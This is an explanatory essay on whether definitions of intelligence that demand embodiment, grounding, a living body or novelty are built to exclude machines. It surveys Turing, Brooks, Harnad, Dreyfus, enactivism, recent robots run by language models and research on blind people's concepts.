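# Definitions of intelligence that require a body or real novelty, and whether they are made to exclude machines

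## How a definition can exclude machines

Intelligence has no agreed definition, and people who study it disagree about whether a computer could have any. They disagree partly about what computers can do and partly about what the word "intelligence" covers. Some philosophers, scientists and popular writers hold that nothing is intelligent unless it has a body, or unless it can do something truly new, and they often conclude that computers are not intelligent. Critics answer that intelligence has no such requirement, that machines already meet it, or that people added it to the definition to exclude machines.

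### What the definitions require

Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) gathers about seventy definitions from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. In 1937 the psychologist W. V. Bingham defined intelligence as "the ability of an organism to solve new problems". David Wechsler, who designed widely used IQ tests, described it as an individual's ability "to act purposefully, think rationally, and deal effectively with the environment". John McCarthy, the computer scientist who named artificial intelligence, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", and added that people, many animals and some machines have it in varying kinds and degrees.

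These look like three wordings of one idea until somebody applies them to a hard case. Suppose a program solves every new problem that anyone gives it. McCarthy could call it intelligent. Bingham's wording shuts it out, because a program is not an organism. Wechsler's could go either way, depending on whether a program is an "individual" and whether it has purposes. Novelty divides them too: Bingham's problems have to be new, while Wechsler and McCarthy do not mention newness. (Bingham can hardly have chosen "organism" with computers in mind, since in 1937 nobody had yet built an electronic one.)

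Psychologists do not agree on a definition of intelligence. Two dozen prominent ones defined it somewhat differently in 1986, as the AI researcher François Chollet recounts in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). But Legg and Hutter see strong similarities among the definitions they collected, and summarize them as an ability to achieve goals in many environments. In *Defining intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) proposed parallel definitions for people and machines, both based on success at novel goals.

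The dispute is stubborn partly because calling something intelligent both describes and praises it. Philosophers call such concepts "thick", and Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) use the term in *Unsocial Intelligence* to argue that whoever sets the boundary of a thick concept also decides what is worth valuing.

Most of the current argument concerns large language models, which are programs trained to predict text. Given a stretch of writing, a model estimates what comes next, and it repeats that step to produce answers, essays or computer code. Amii's *What is Intelligence?* points out that the model's sentences can differ from any in its training text. Chatbots run on these models, and so do AI agents, which use software tools to carry out longer tasks.

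Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is a machine with roughly the breadth and depth of human cognitive abilities, but authors differ on what a machine must do to qualify. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as systems that "outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak proposed a test in which a machine must go into an average American home and make coffee, which requires a body of some sort. The *Levels of AGI* framework of 2023 leaves out physical tasks, and Blili-Hamelin and colleagues complain that it gives no reason for doing so.

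### Conditions, tests and evidence

A necessary condition, or requirement, is something whose absence guarantees the absence of something else. The philosopher Swartz (1997), in *The Concepts of Necessary Conditions and Sufficient Conditions*, gives the example of air, without which humans cannot live. A sufficient condition is something whose presence guarantees something else. Having a ticket is necessary for winning a lottery but not sufficient. The claim "intelligence requires a body" makes having a body a necessary condition for intelligence.

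A full definition would list conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. Swartz defines a square this way in seven lines (four sides, all straight, all equal, and so on) but warns that few concepts can be defined so easily. No such definition of intelligence is generally accepted. Writers on machines usually offer only one or two necessary conditions. A necessary condition on its own can rule things out, but meeting it doesn't show that something is intelligent, just as having four sides doesn't show that a figure is a square.

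Definitions are easy to confuse with tests, and tests with evidence. Wine, for example, is defined roughly as fermented grape juice. A test for wine is a procedure with a pass mark, such as a chemist's assay. Evidence is anything that makes it more or less likely that a bottle holds wine, including the label, the smell and the assay result. A good test can sometimes be wrong without the definition having to change. Some people have deliberately merged definition and test. In 1923 the psychologist E. G. Boring defined intelligence as whatever intelligence tests measure, so by his definition the tests could not measure the wrong thing.

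### The argument and three ways to resist it

The reasoning from a definition to a verdict on machines has a simple form:

1. Anything intelligent has feature C.
2. No machine has C.
3. So no machine is intelligent.

Anyone who accepts that intelligence requires some property C, and that machines lack C, must also accept that machines are not intelligent. C can be almost anything. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the mathematician Alan Turing considered a version in which C is an immortal soul that God has given only to men and women. He also quoted the surgeon Geoffrey Jefferson, who said in 1949 that no machine equals a brain until it writes a sonnet or a concerto because of emotions it has felt.

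Pothos and Widdows (2025) take a milder position in *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences*. They name invention, complex inference, embodiment and self-awareness, along with language, as ingredients of the highest human accomplishments, such as symphonies and scientific theories. They think current chatbots fall short because they have no body and apparently no awareness. But they accept that chatbots seem to satisfy traditional notions of intelligence, so their requirements apply to the highest accomplishments and not to intelligence itself.

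One way to resist the argument is to find something intelligent that lacks C. Pothos and Widdows report that New Caledonian crows make hooked tools to catch insects. If a crow thinks and has no immortal soul, then thinking does not require a soul.

One can also look for a machine that has C. Nobody can inspect a machine for a soul, but Turing replied that an omnipotent God could give one to an elephant if He saw fit, and so could give one to a machine. He also thought people feel sure that machines will never have certain features because they have seen thousands of machines, most of them ugly, narrow in purpose and useless for anything slightly different, and assume that machines in general are like that. Inspecting existing machines can support the claim that no machine *has* C, but not the claim that none *could*.

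The remaining reply is that people require C only to guarantee the conclusion. Turing hinted at this as well. He found it odd that the theological argument grouped animals with machines, because he thought living things differ much more from lifeless things than humans do from other animals. He also connected the argument's popularity with a wish to believe that "Man is in some subtle way superior to the rest of creation".

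This reply is weaker than it seems, because a person can adopt a true claim for a bad reason, so exposing the motive does not make the requirement false. But it can remove the support for the requirement. If the only reason to require C is that C excludes machines, the argument assumes its conclusion, and an opponent need not accept the requirement. To rebut the charge, a defender needs another reason for C, preferably one that also applies to people and animals. Each of the three replies shows at most that this argument has failed to prove that a machine is not intelligent, which does not establish that the machine is intelligent.

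Some writers deny that intelligence has a single essential feature. The archaeologists Desmond and Haslam, in *What is intelligent life?*, hold that intelligence is a label for a jumble of separate traits that helped our ancestors to thrive. If that is right, there may be no single feature C that everything intelligent must have. But Desmond and Haslam also think that the label means little more than "like a human being", and that the search for AGI therefore misses the point.

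### Three strengths of "requires"

"Wine requires grapes" can be a claim about what the word "wine" means. On that reading, wine is fermented grape juice by definition, so a chemist who mixes a molecularly identical drink from bottled chemicals has not made wine, and no tasting could prove otherwise. Anyone who objects is objecting to how people use the word.

The same sentence can be a causal claim that nothing could come to have the taste and chemistry of wine without grapes going into it. The chemist's drink would refute that claim if it had the same taste and chemistry.

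The sentence can also be a rule of thumb about evidence. A winery that has bought no grapes this year is probably not making wine. That is a fair reason for doubt before anyone opens a bottle, but a careful test of what is in the bottle outweighs it.

Philosophers have long distinguished between meaning and cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions* gives examples of both. Water and oxygen are causally necessary for human life, while being born within the sound of Bow Bells is necessary for being a Cockney because that is the traditional definition of the word. A baby born elsewhere doesn't count as a Cockney but need not differ in any other way.

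The claim that intelligence requires a body can be meant in three ways. If the requirement is part of the definition, a machine without a body would not count as intelligent even if it could run a government and write good novels. If the requirement is causal, a single intelligent machine without a body would refute it, although the two sides would first have to agree on some mark of intelligence that did not already include having a body. If the lack of a body is only evidence against intelligence, it lowers the initial odds that a machine is intelligent, because nearly everything that people have called intelligent has had a body, but the machine's performance can raise those odds again.

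The replies to the three-line argument work better against some of the three kinds of requirement than others. A single counterexample, such as one clever crow, refutes a requirement of meaning or of cause, but a rule of thumb can have a few exceptions. The complaint about motives is strongest against requirements of meaning, because the truth of a causal claim depends on what happens in the world, regardless of who proposed it or why.

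A definition can exclude machines unfairly when someone defends a causal claim and then draws a conclusion that only a claim about meaning would support. Findings about how children learn by handling things may support a causal claim about how intelligence develops, but they do not show that "intelligence" means something bodily, and they do not justify ignoring what a machine does. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, an AI researcher writing for the Long Now Foundation, describes critics for whom a model cannot be intelligent no matter what it does. To defend that position, critics must either make the requirement part of what "intelligence" means or have a causal claim so secure that no performance could cast doubt on it. In a footnote, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues sketch a similar worry about whether human-like results depend on human-like processes. They argue that this is an empirical question and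 that a definition is a poor way to settle it.

A definition can also include machines by stipulation. In *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2006) required that a concept of intelligence not be tied to particular senses or to particular hardware, "such as silicon or biological neurons". They wanted to compare systems as different as a monkey and a learning algorithm, a reason that does not depend on whether machines turn out to be intelligent. But someone who thinks that intelligence is bodily by nature can reasonably object that they assumed the answer.

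### Turing's substitute for a definition

Turing declined to define thinking. If the meaning of "machine" and "think" lay in common usage, he wrote, we would find out whether machines can think by taking an opinion poll, which he considered absurd. He replaced the question with a game. An interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman in another room and tries to work out which is which, while the man tries to mislead. Then a machine takes the man's part. In the version that became famous, the interrogator has to tell the machine from a human being.

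Turing had the players type their answers in order to draw "a fairly sharp line between the physical and the intellectual capacities of a man". The interrogator cannot see, touch or hear the players. Turing saw little point in making a thinking machine more human by dressing it in artificial flesh, and he did not wish "to penalise the machine for its inability to shine in beauty competitions", or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane.

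Turing did not make success in the imitation game a requirement for thinking. Machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what people do, and he considered this a very strong objection to treating failure as decisive. He thought the objection need not trouble anyone if a machine did play well. Success is therefore sufficient for thinking but not necessary, which is why the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science notes that the test is not a definition. Turing said on the radio in 1952, "I don't want to give a definition of thinking."

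Shieber (2008), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, observes that arguments against the Turing test as a sufficient condition for intelligence work by showing that intelligence logically requires something beyond behaviour. The best-known example is the philosopher Ned Block's imaginary creature, which converses perfectly by looking up a stored response to every possible input. Most people would say it isn't intelligent. But by one calculation cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, a table for only fifty exchanges would need about 10^22278 entries, far more than the observable universe could hold. Block's creature may show that good conversation and intelligence differ in meaning, but it gives much less reason to doubt the intelligence of a real machine that converses well. According to the same entry, however, other ways to fake intelligence may be physically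 possible.

Defenders of the body's role in intelligence object instead that Turing set up his game in a way that removed the body. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues regard any ranking of mental over physical tasks as a value judgement. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad proposed a "Total Turing Test" that only a robot with something like human senses and movement could pass. He also thinks it quite likely that a machine needs those robotic capacities even to converse successfully. That is a causal requirement, and the typed game can test it. If a machine without those capacities conversed successfully under long and expert questioning, that would be strong evidence against the requirement.

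## What it means to say intelligence needs a body

Philosophers and AI researchers use "embodiment" to mean having a body, but they disagree about what a body has to do before it counts. Wolfendale (2021), in *Artificial Bodies and the Promise of Abstraction*, observes that advocates of embodiment agree mostly on what they reject. They oppose the view, found from Plato through Descartes to early AI research, that thinking is abstract reasoning of the kind mathematicians do. They consider making tea in an unfamiliar kitchen more typical of human problem-solving than proving that there are infinitely many primes.

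At least four requirements go by the name of embodiment:

- physical presence: an intelligent thing must exist as a physical object or, on a stronger reading, have a body of its own that can push, carry and bump into things
- a loop of sensing and acting: what it does must change what it senses, and what it senses must guide what it does
- grounding: its words or symbols must connect to things in the world and not only to other symbols
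- a living body: it must keep itself in existence by its own activity

Wolfendale draws similar distinctions. He says the human body gives thought a physical home, connects it causally to an environment, and gives it an immediate practical grip on that environment. These three functions occur together in people, but he sees no reason why they must. For example, a human brain could control an android from a distance.

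He also warns against generalizing from people to every possible mind. People judge the direction of a noise with a shortcut that depends on the distance between their ears. That helps explain human hearing, but it doesn't follow that all thinking consists of shortcuts fitted to a particular body.

### Physical presence

On the weak reading, intelligence needs a body only in the sense that anything that thinks has to be made of something physical. This is almost impossible to deny, because a program does nothing until hardware runs it. A chatbot meets this causal requirement, since chips in a data centre are as physical as brains.

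The stronger reading needs an argument, and *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment* (Tan and Jaiswal, 2023) offers one for AGI. The paper adopts a definition of AGI as a system that equals or surpasses people across diverse tasks and in a broad range of environments. Much of what people do is physical, so a system that cannot act physically falls short of AGI. Tan and Jaiswal call this the clearest of their arguments and perhaps the least interesting.

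The argument works, but only because the definition counts tasks that need a body, so the requirement comes from what the term is defined to mean. Somebody who defines AGI by learning, planning and reasoning can reply that the rest is robotics. Tan and Jaiswal answer that the same logic would let one remove vision and language too, and that earlier AI research oversimplified its problems in this way. That is a fair complaint about AGI, since the concept is meant to be broad. It is much less persuasive about intelligence in general, since people who lose the use of their hands are still intelligent.

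Tan and Jaiswal also argue that even abstract planning depends on a body. A robot cannot choose a feasible route unless it allows for headroom and for the weight the floor will bear. But an architect allows for both when designing a building that does not exist yet. Although a planner certainly needs information about bodies and spaces, this does not settle whether it has to get that information by moving around. Rodney Brooks tried to answer that question with robots.

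### A loop of sensing and acting

Anyone who tilts a box to find out what is rattling inside is using a loop of sensing and acting. Robohub describes an example from the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes together. Experienced players turn a shape on the screen while they work out where it goes, rather than only imagining it turning, and they solve the problem faster that way.

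Early AI researchers mostly did without such loops. Their programs worked on symbols that stood for objects and facts, and the researchers assumed that cameras and other sensors would eventually supply the symbols. Shakey, a mobile robot of the late 1960s and early 1970s, built a symbolic description of its surroundings and used it to plan its movements. It worked because its makers had prepared rooms that were bare except for large painted blocks and wedges.

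*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) proposes the "physical grounding hypothesis", which holds that an intelligent system needs representations grounded in the physical world, so it must be connected to that world through sensors and motors. Brooks wrote that "typed input and output are no longer of interest".

Brooks argued partly from evolution. Single-celled life appeared about 3.5 billion years ago, and the first fish and vertebrates about 550 million years ago. Humans in roughly their present form are 2.5 million years old by his count, writing is less than 5,000 years old, and expert knowledge has existed for a few hundred years. The abilities to move, sense and stay alive therefore took nearly all of evolutionary time to develop. Brooks concluded that these abilities were the hard part, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature has them.

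Brooks's other argument, which came from engineering, was that "the world is its own best model". A complete internal model of a room is hard to build, and it goes out of date when somebody moves a chair. The room itself is always up to date and contains every detail, so a robot does better to look at it often than to remember a lot about it.

Brooks built robots that worked this way. The first, Allen, treated every sonar echo as a force pushing it away, stronger for nearer objects, and moved in the direction of the combined force. A second layer of control made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places. Genghis walked over rough ground on six legs without any central record of where its legs were. Herbert wandered around offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. The parts of its program that found a can, moved the arm and closed the hand sent one another no messages.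 The arm started to move when the wheels stopped, and the hand closed when something came between its fingers, so a person could also hand Herbert a can.

Brooks clarified that a robot may have partial models of the world, though some readers thought he had banned internal models altogether. *Intelligence without Representation*, a historical review that shares its title with one of his papers, quotes this clarification.

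Brooks said his hypothesis was empirical, so the requirement for a body is causal. The following year he said that he expected the approach to cover all of human intelligence, and that evidence would show whether he was right. The evidence has since counted against that larger claim. As Tan and Jaiswal acknowledge, GPT-4 passed the American bar exam, and it handles the kind of typed input Brooks dismissed. The evolutionary timeline didn't settle much either. Brooks considered the rival reading, that progress sped up because symbols had evolved, and rejected it because robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his. That was good evidence about how to build a robot in 1990, but it is little evidence about how to build a system that can draft a contract.

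The title of his paper makes the point that an elephant can have intelligence worth studying even though it doesn't play chess. By the same standard, it is unfair to dismiss a chess program because it can't walk.

Other critics agreed that intelligence requires acting and sensing the results, but questioned whether it requires a robot. In *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to Brooks, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too. A program that deletes a file and then detects that the disk is less full has acted and sensed the result. Tan and Jaiswal's definition of embodiment also allows for software environments, because it covers engagement with "a physical or virtual environment", though they want the engagement to mirror human experience.

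The loop seems to add knowledge of cause and effect that a large enough collection of data would not, since someone who pushes things learns what pushing does. Beaulieu and Kriegman (2023), in *Glamour muscles*, think that acting only makes this learning more efficient. A machine that chooses its own actions may work out causes faster, but a machine that never acts could work them out from good enough observations. They also see nothing special about physical movement, and suggest that a language model that took part in shaping how people use words would have a linguistic counterpart of a body.

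### Symbols that connect to things

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asked how the symbols in a machine could have meaning for the machine itself. People can read meaning into a computer's output, as they can with the words in a book, but the words mean nothing to the book.

Harnad compares the machine's position to learning Chinese from a dictionary that explains Chinese words in Chinese. Each word you look up leads only to more characters, and you could keep looking them up forever without reaching anything else. A codebreaker might manage by using what she knows of another language, but a machine that has only symbols has no other language to draw on. So some symbols must get their meaning from something other than symbols.

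Harnad's answer was that perception can connect words to things. A system that can recognize horses and stripes when it sees them can connect the words "horse" and "stripes" to what it sees. If it then reads that a zebra is a horse with stripes, it can recognize a zebra the first time it sees one, so only some words need a direct connection to perception. He suggested that neural networks, programs that learn patterns from examples, could supply this connection by learning which sensory features distinguish each category.

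The argument builds on John Searle's Chinese Room of 1980, as *Not Cheating on the Turing Test* (2022) explains. Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for matching symbols and understands none of it. Searle concluded that running a program is not enough for a computer to understand, and Harnad used the same example to specify a better machine. His Total Turing Test therefore calls for a robot. *Codes, communication and cognition* (2019) explains that the robot must be as good as people at identifying and dealing with the things its words refer to. Harnad does not require every human sense. *Language Writ Large* (2024), which includes an exchange between Harnad and GPT-4, treats Helen Keller, who was blind and deaf, as having had enough contact with the world to ground her words.

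This argument combines two claims. The first is about meaning, in the sense used for wine and grapes: a symbol doesn't count as understood unless something links it to what it stands for. The second is Harnad's causal claim, also made in *What It Feels Like To Hear Voices* (2008), that a machine needs such links to hold a typed conversation well. Someone could accept the first claim and still find that a machine without such links converses well.

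In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller illustrated the problem with a well-known thought experiment in *Climbing towards NLU*. Two English speakers are stranded on separate islands and exchange messages by an undersea telegraph cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is very good at finding patterns, and in time it can predict how one islander will answer the other. Then it cuts the cable and starts answering one of the islanders itself.

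The octopus handles small talk well. When the islander describes a coconut catapult she has built, it replies with praise, because it has seen people on the line praise things before. Finally she writes that a bear is chasing her and asks what she can do with only some sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't help. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation between words and something outside language, chiefly what a speaker intends to communicate. They conclude that a system trained only on words cannot learn meaning.

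Bender and Koller stipulate that the octopus in their thought experiment is extremely intelligent, even though it fails to understand English. As written, the story is about an intelligent creature with the wrong data. It becomes an argument about intelligence only if we add that intelligence requires understanding language, a premise that would exclude real octopuses and human infants.

The bear example is also a prediction that the islander's question would expose the impostor, and it has held up poorly. The language models of 2020 gave comical answers to that question, while a current chatbot gives sensible advice about backing away and making noise. Bender and Koller can reply that good advice doesn't prove understanding, which defends their claim about meaning but abandons the prediction. They were also discussing systems trained only on text, and allowed that other kinds of data might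 change the result. Many current models also learn from images, which brings them closer to what Harnad sketched.

Tan and Jaiswal argue that knowledge has its roots in bodies, using the example of a banana. Any explanation of why a banana of a certain shade is safe to eat, they say, ultimately rests on people having eaten similar bananas without coming to harm. They may be right about knowledge, but the bodies in their example belong to other people. Most of what anyone knows about poison comes from other people's experience, so the example is at least as good an argument for learning from testimony.

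Some roboticists think that the grounding problem is a mistake or has already been solved. *Symbol Emergence in Robotics* (2015) calls it ill-posed because it presupposes a mind full of unattached symbols that must then be connected to the world. The same survey discusses a paper in which Luc Steels, whose robots develop shared words for what they see, announced that the problem had been solved. Neither response helps a system that has only text, but these roboticists, like Harnad, assume that a machine can have grounded symbols.

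### Knowing what matters

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who began criticizing AI in the 1960s, thought the deeper problem was relevance. Wolfendale's example is a program that cooks an omelette by reasoning from stated facts. It must be told that a hotter pan cooks eggs faster, and that rain outside, the colour of the plates and the day of the week make no difference. Almost anything could matter, and nobody can list everything that doesn't. AI researchers call this a form of the frame problem.

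In *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), Dreyfus argued that adding more rules would never enable a program to pick out the relevant facts. Each rule for doing so applies only in some situations, so the program needs another rule to tell it when to use the first, and then a rule for using that one. People escape this regress because they are already in a situation, with needs that make some things important and bodily skills that make some things look usable, rather than starting from a neutral list of facts. A hungry cook sees a pan as something to grab by the handle, without having to work out that the handle matters.

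Dreyfus held that people recognize what is relevant partly through their bodies, so his requirement is causal. He had good reason to apply it to the programs of his day, which worked from explicit rules, and their later difficulties with common sense supported his argument. But the regress is a problem only for a system that uses rules to decide what is relevant. Neural networks learn from examples which features of a situation to respond to, without anyone writing the rules. Dreyfus saw this, and in his 1992 edition he answered that a network would generalize as people do only if it had needs and a body like theirs.

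That answer is a riskier claim. Current chatbots can explain how to cook an omelette in the rain without remarking on the rain, and they have neither hunger nor hands. A follower of Dreyfus can say that their sense of relevance comes from billions of sentences by people who do get hungry. That seems right about where the skill comes from, but it means accepting that a system can have the skill without the body. In 2021 Wolfendale thought that networks still lacked a related ability, to reconsider what is relevant when a problem changes, but he saw this as a problem of how to organize a system.

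The needs in Dreyfus's argument lead to a stricter view, that a system is intelligent only if things matter to it. A chatbot may be able to pick out what matters to a cook without anything mattering to the chatbot itself.

### A body that has to stay alive

In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed that living things are systems that continually produce themselves. A cell makes the molecules it consists of, including those in the membrane that separates it from its surroundings, and it falls apart when this process stops. They named this "autopoiesis", from the Greek for self-making. They went on to equate living with knowing, so in their view even a bacterium is a cognitive system.

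Evan Thompson developed the idea in *Mind in Life* (2007), a central text of enactivism, which holds that minds arise from the activity of living bodies in their surroundings. He considers a bacterium swimming towards sugar. Sugar is food only because an organism needs it, and given that need, the bacterium can do well or badly at finding it. Ezequiel Di Paolo, another enactivist, argued in 2005 that self-production was not quite enough, and that a system must also monitor and regulate its own condition so that it can act before it falls apart.

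The argument from life to intelligence is roughly that intelligence means coping well with things that matter. Things matter to a system only if it has something at stake, and it has something at stake only if it must act to keep itself in existence. A computer doesn't have to do this, so on this view nothing matters to it, and what looks like its intelligence belongs to the people whose purposes it serves.

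When enactivists say intelligence needs a body, they are defining what thinking is rather than predicting that lifeless machines will fail at some task, so a machine that did everything people do would not by itself refute them. The vulnerable step in their argument is the claim that only a struggle to survive puts something at stake. A dying mathematician may care more about finishing a proof than about living another week. Enactivists can reply that she could never have cared about a proof if she hadn't first been the kind of creature that needs food. But that is a claim about how caring came about, and it needs biological evidence more than a definition.

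Beaulieu and Kriegman accept much of this and argue that robots fall short of it. Many engineers who call their machines embodied mean only that the machines move. Beaulieu and Kriegman compare such bodies to "glamour muscles", because they look lifelike but don't do what living bodies do. People design the body, maintain it and decide what it can sense. A robot with light sensors can't turn them into smoke detectors unless somebody designs it to. A phone can beep when its battery runs low, but running out does it no lasting harm, and it works perfectly well when someone plugs it in the next day. Being fragile isn't enough either, since whirlpools and soufflés are fragile but do nothing to keep themselves from falling apart.

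They see embodiment as the continuing activity by which a system helps build, change and preserve itself. They point to the cyberneticist Gordon Pask, who in the 1950s grew metal threads in a chemical solution and supplied energy for growth only where the threads responded usefully to sound. The threads became sensitive to vibration, although he had not designed a part for hearing. They conclude that a program unable to move through space might, in the right conditions, be more embodied than a robot that walks and talks.

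They do not say that any such program exists, and they firmly class language models as lifeless. Their argument for this kind of body is also largely causal. They expect it to make machines more flexible and able to develop abilities that nobody planned, and an experiment could show them wrong. They also allow that a system might strive to preserve an identity or a commitment, which makes their view depend much less on metabolism.

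Bruiger takes a similar position in *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* He says embodiment includes depending on an environment, so that the environment matters to the system itself. He thinks a fully autonomous AGI would need an artificial version of that dependence, and he doubts that people could build such an AGI or control it if they did.

### Six cases

The same thing can meet one of the four requirements and fail another. In the table, the paralysed person is awake but cannot move, even to blink. The brain in a vat comes from a thought experiment in philosophy, in which a tank of nutrients keeps a brain alive while a computer feeds it signals.

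| | Physical presence | Loop of sensing and acting | Grounding | Living body |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | As hardware, with no body of its own | Slight: its replies affect what people type next | Disputed | No |
| Software agent | As hardware, with no body of its own | Yes, in software | Disputed | No |
| Robot run by a language model | Yes | Yes | Yes, for things it can recognize and handle | No |
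| Bacterium | Yes | Yes | Has no words or symbols to ground | Yes |
| Fully paralysed person | Yes | Senses but cannot act, unless a device reads brain signals | Yes | Yes |
| Brain in a vat | As tissue, with no body of its own | Yes, if the computer simulates a world that responds | Disputed | Partly: its cells live, but the vat maintains them |

A paralysed person who cannot act on anything is a problem for the claim that intelligence requires a working loop of sensing and acting. She can still follow a conversation and plan her will, so she is intelligent by any ordinary standard. A defender of the claim can reply that she had a working loop for years and learned to think by using it. That is plausible, but it means an intelligent thing needs the loop only while it is learning. A machine could then meet the requirement by training in a real or simulated body and running without one afterwards.

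People disagree more about the brain in the vat. If it has spent its whole life there, it is hard to say whether its word "tree" refers to trees, to patterns in the computer or to nothing. Diego Cosmelli and Evan Thompson argued in 2011 that the tank would have to regulate the brain's chemistry and answer its signals moment by moment, and that equipment able to do this would amount to a substitute body. If they are right, the example suggests that a body can be made of pumps and circuits, but it doesn't show that a mind can do without one.

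Only the living-body requirement excludes robots. A robot has physical presence even on the strong reading. Brooks built robots in order to have a loop between sensing and acting, and Harnad insists that his candidate be a robot. If people say computers can't be intelligent because they lack bodies, and they mean any of the other three requirements, they have given a reason to attach a computer to a robot.

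Bacteria meet the living-body requirement, and no robot in use today does. Enactivists can accept this consistently, since a necessary condition need not be sufficient, and they can say that a bacterium has only the beginnings of a mind. But it shows how far their concept of intelligence has moved from the ordinary one, which people apply to chess players and crows but seldom to bacteria. Even this requirement excludes only machines that don't maintain themselves, and somebody may one day build one that does.

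### What robots run by language models can do

Brooks recently wrote that the term "Embodied AI" was "having its moment in the sun", in a post that Wladawsky-Berger (2026) quotes. The robots attracting this attention often use a model adapted from a language model. Engineers take a network trained on text and images and train it further on recordings of robots at work, until it can turn a camera picture and a spoken or written instruction into arm and hand movements.

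By the start of 2026 such robots could do a fair range of household and workshop chores. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence showed one tidying kitchens and bedrooms in homes that had not appeared in its training data. In November the company reported robots that made espresso drinks for a whole day, folded unfamiliar laundry and assembled cardboard boxes. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, released in September 2025, paired a model that plans with a model that controls the robot's movements. In one demonstration it looked up the local recycling rules and then sorted rubbish into the right bins. The companies ran and reported these demonstrations themselves. Because the results date from 2025, they indicate the minimum that such robots can do in late 2026.

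The robots also had clear weaknesses. When 1X began taking orders for a household humanoid in October 2025, it planned to have human operators control the robot remotely for chores it had not learned. Brooks, still a critic after founding several robotics companies, argued that autumn that humanoids would not become dexterous by watching videos of people, because human hands rely heavily on touch, which video doesn't record.

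Tan and Jaiswal ask for more than any of these demonstrations provides. They believe that most discerning researchers will not accept a system as AGI until it has successfully controlled a robot in "live, uncontrolled interactions for an extended period of time". They reason that the real world is unpredictable, never repeats itself exactly and doesn't pause, and that billions of people who could never pass a bar exam cope with it every day. This prediction about what would persuade researchers is separate from their claim that AGI cannot emerge without a body. A system could have general intelligence before it passed their test or convinced anyone.

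Wozniak's test was whether a robot could make coffee in a stranger's kitchen. Thompson could still deny that a robot that passed was thinking, because the robot would lose nothing if the coffee never got made.

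## Evidence on whether thinking needs a body

If thinking depends on the body, people who have missed some part of ordinary bodily experience should think less well, in ways that match what they missed. John Locke made a prediction of this kind in the seventeenth century, when he held that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. On this view, someone blind from birth who heard that marigolds are yellow might repeat the word and suppose it described how the petals feel.

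Cases of people without sight, hands or the power to act can show whether thinking requires those things, but not whether it requires a living body, because all these people are alive.

### Learning about things one cannot see

Turing proposed building a machine that would learn as a child does. It would have no legs and might have no eyes, but he thought this didn't matter much, and cited Helen Keller as an example. An illness left her blind and deaf at nineteen months, and her teacher, Anne Sullivan, taught her language by spelling words into her hand. Turing concluded that education needs only communication in both directions between teacher and pupil, "by some means or other".

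Keller is a clear counterexample to the claim that intelligence requires sight or hearing. She is much weaker evidence against the claim that it requires a body, since she could touch, taste, smell and walk, and she learned the word "water" with one hand under a pump. Turing's own condition also involves a kind of feedback loop, because the pupil has to answer and the teacher has to respond. A language model learns mostly from fixed text, which gives it no feedback, although the later training in which people rate its replies is closer to what Turing had in mind.

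Keller was one exceptional person. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested twenty adults who had been blind from birth, twenty sighted adults of similar age and education, and thirty-five sighted people online. The first two groups got animal names on cards, in Braille or in print. They ranked the animals by size and height, and sorted them into piles by shape, skin texture and colour.

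On average, the blind and sighted groups ranked the animals by size in nearly the same order, and 15 of the 20 blind participants judged elephants bigger than rhinos, compared with 19 of the 20 sighted ones. The correlation between the two groups' sorting was 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, where 1 is perfect agreement. Individual blind participants were less reliable than these averages suggest. On size, their rankings agreed with those of the online group about 50% of the time, compared with 81% for the sighted participants in the laboratory. The groups agreed much less on colour, with a correlation of 0.35, and no blind participant sorted colours as the sighted participants did.

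Kim and colleagues concluded that blind people mostly infer what an animal looks like from what kind of animal it is, rather than remembering what sighted people tell them. If they relied on what they were told, colour should have been the easiest feature, which it wasn't, since sighted people can describe an animal's colour in a word or two but struggle to describe its shape. When asked which of a parrot, an ostrich and a giraffe had the odd shape out, most sighted people chose the parrot, while most blind people chose the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Nearly a third of the blind participants thought elephants have fur, as most land mammals do. More than half said that sharks have scales, which few sighted people said. Sharks do have scales, but they are too fine to see easily.

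Another possibility is that sighted people seldom mention what colour animals are, though they easily could. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) made a similar argument in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, a reply to Kim and colleagues that used large collections of text. If they are right, blind people know less about animals' colours because they seldom hear them described, and the gap is poor evidence that words can't convey the facts.

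Knowing that flamingos are pink is still different from having seen pink. The neuroscientist Alfonso Caramazza told the Harvard Gazette (2019) that blind people learn about red "the way you and I learn about quarks". Nobody has seen a quark, yet physicists reason about quarks very well. If people could think only about what they had sensed, nobody could think about most of physics, just as blind people could not think about colour.

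Brain scans suggest that sighted people have knowledge of this second kind as well. Xiaoying Wang and colleagues, in *Two Forms of Knowledge Representations in the Human Brain* (2020), compared the brain regions that support knowledge of objects' colours in sighted people and in people blind from birth or early life. A region near the front of the left temporal lobe supported this knowledge in both groups. Other regions supported it only in the sighted, including one in the visual system. Lu, Wang and Bi, in *Object color knowledge representation in the brain of color-blind* (2023), identify that region as the posterior fusiform gyrus. A sighted person therefore seems to store the knowledge that roses are red in two forms, one that comes from seeing roses and another that doesn't depend on sight.

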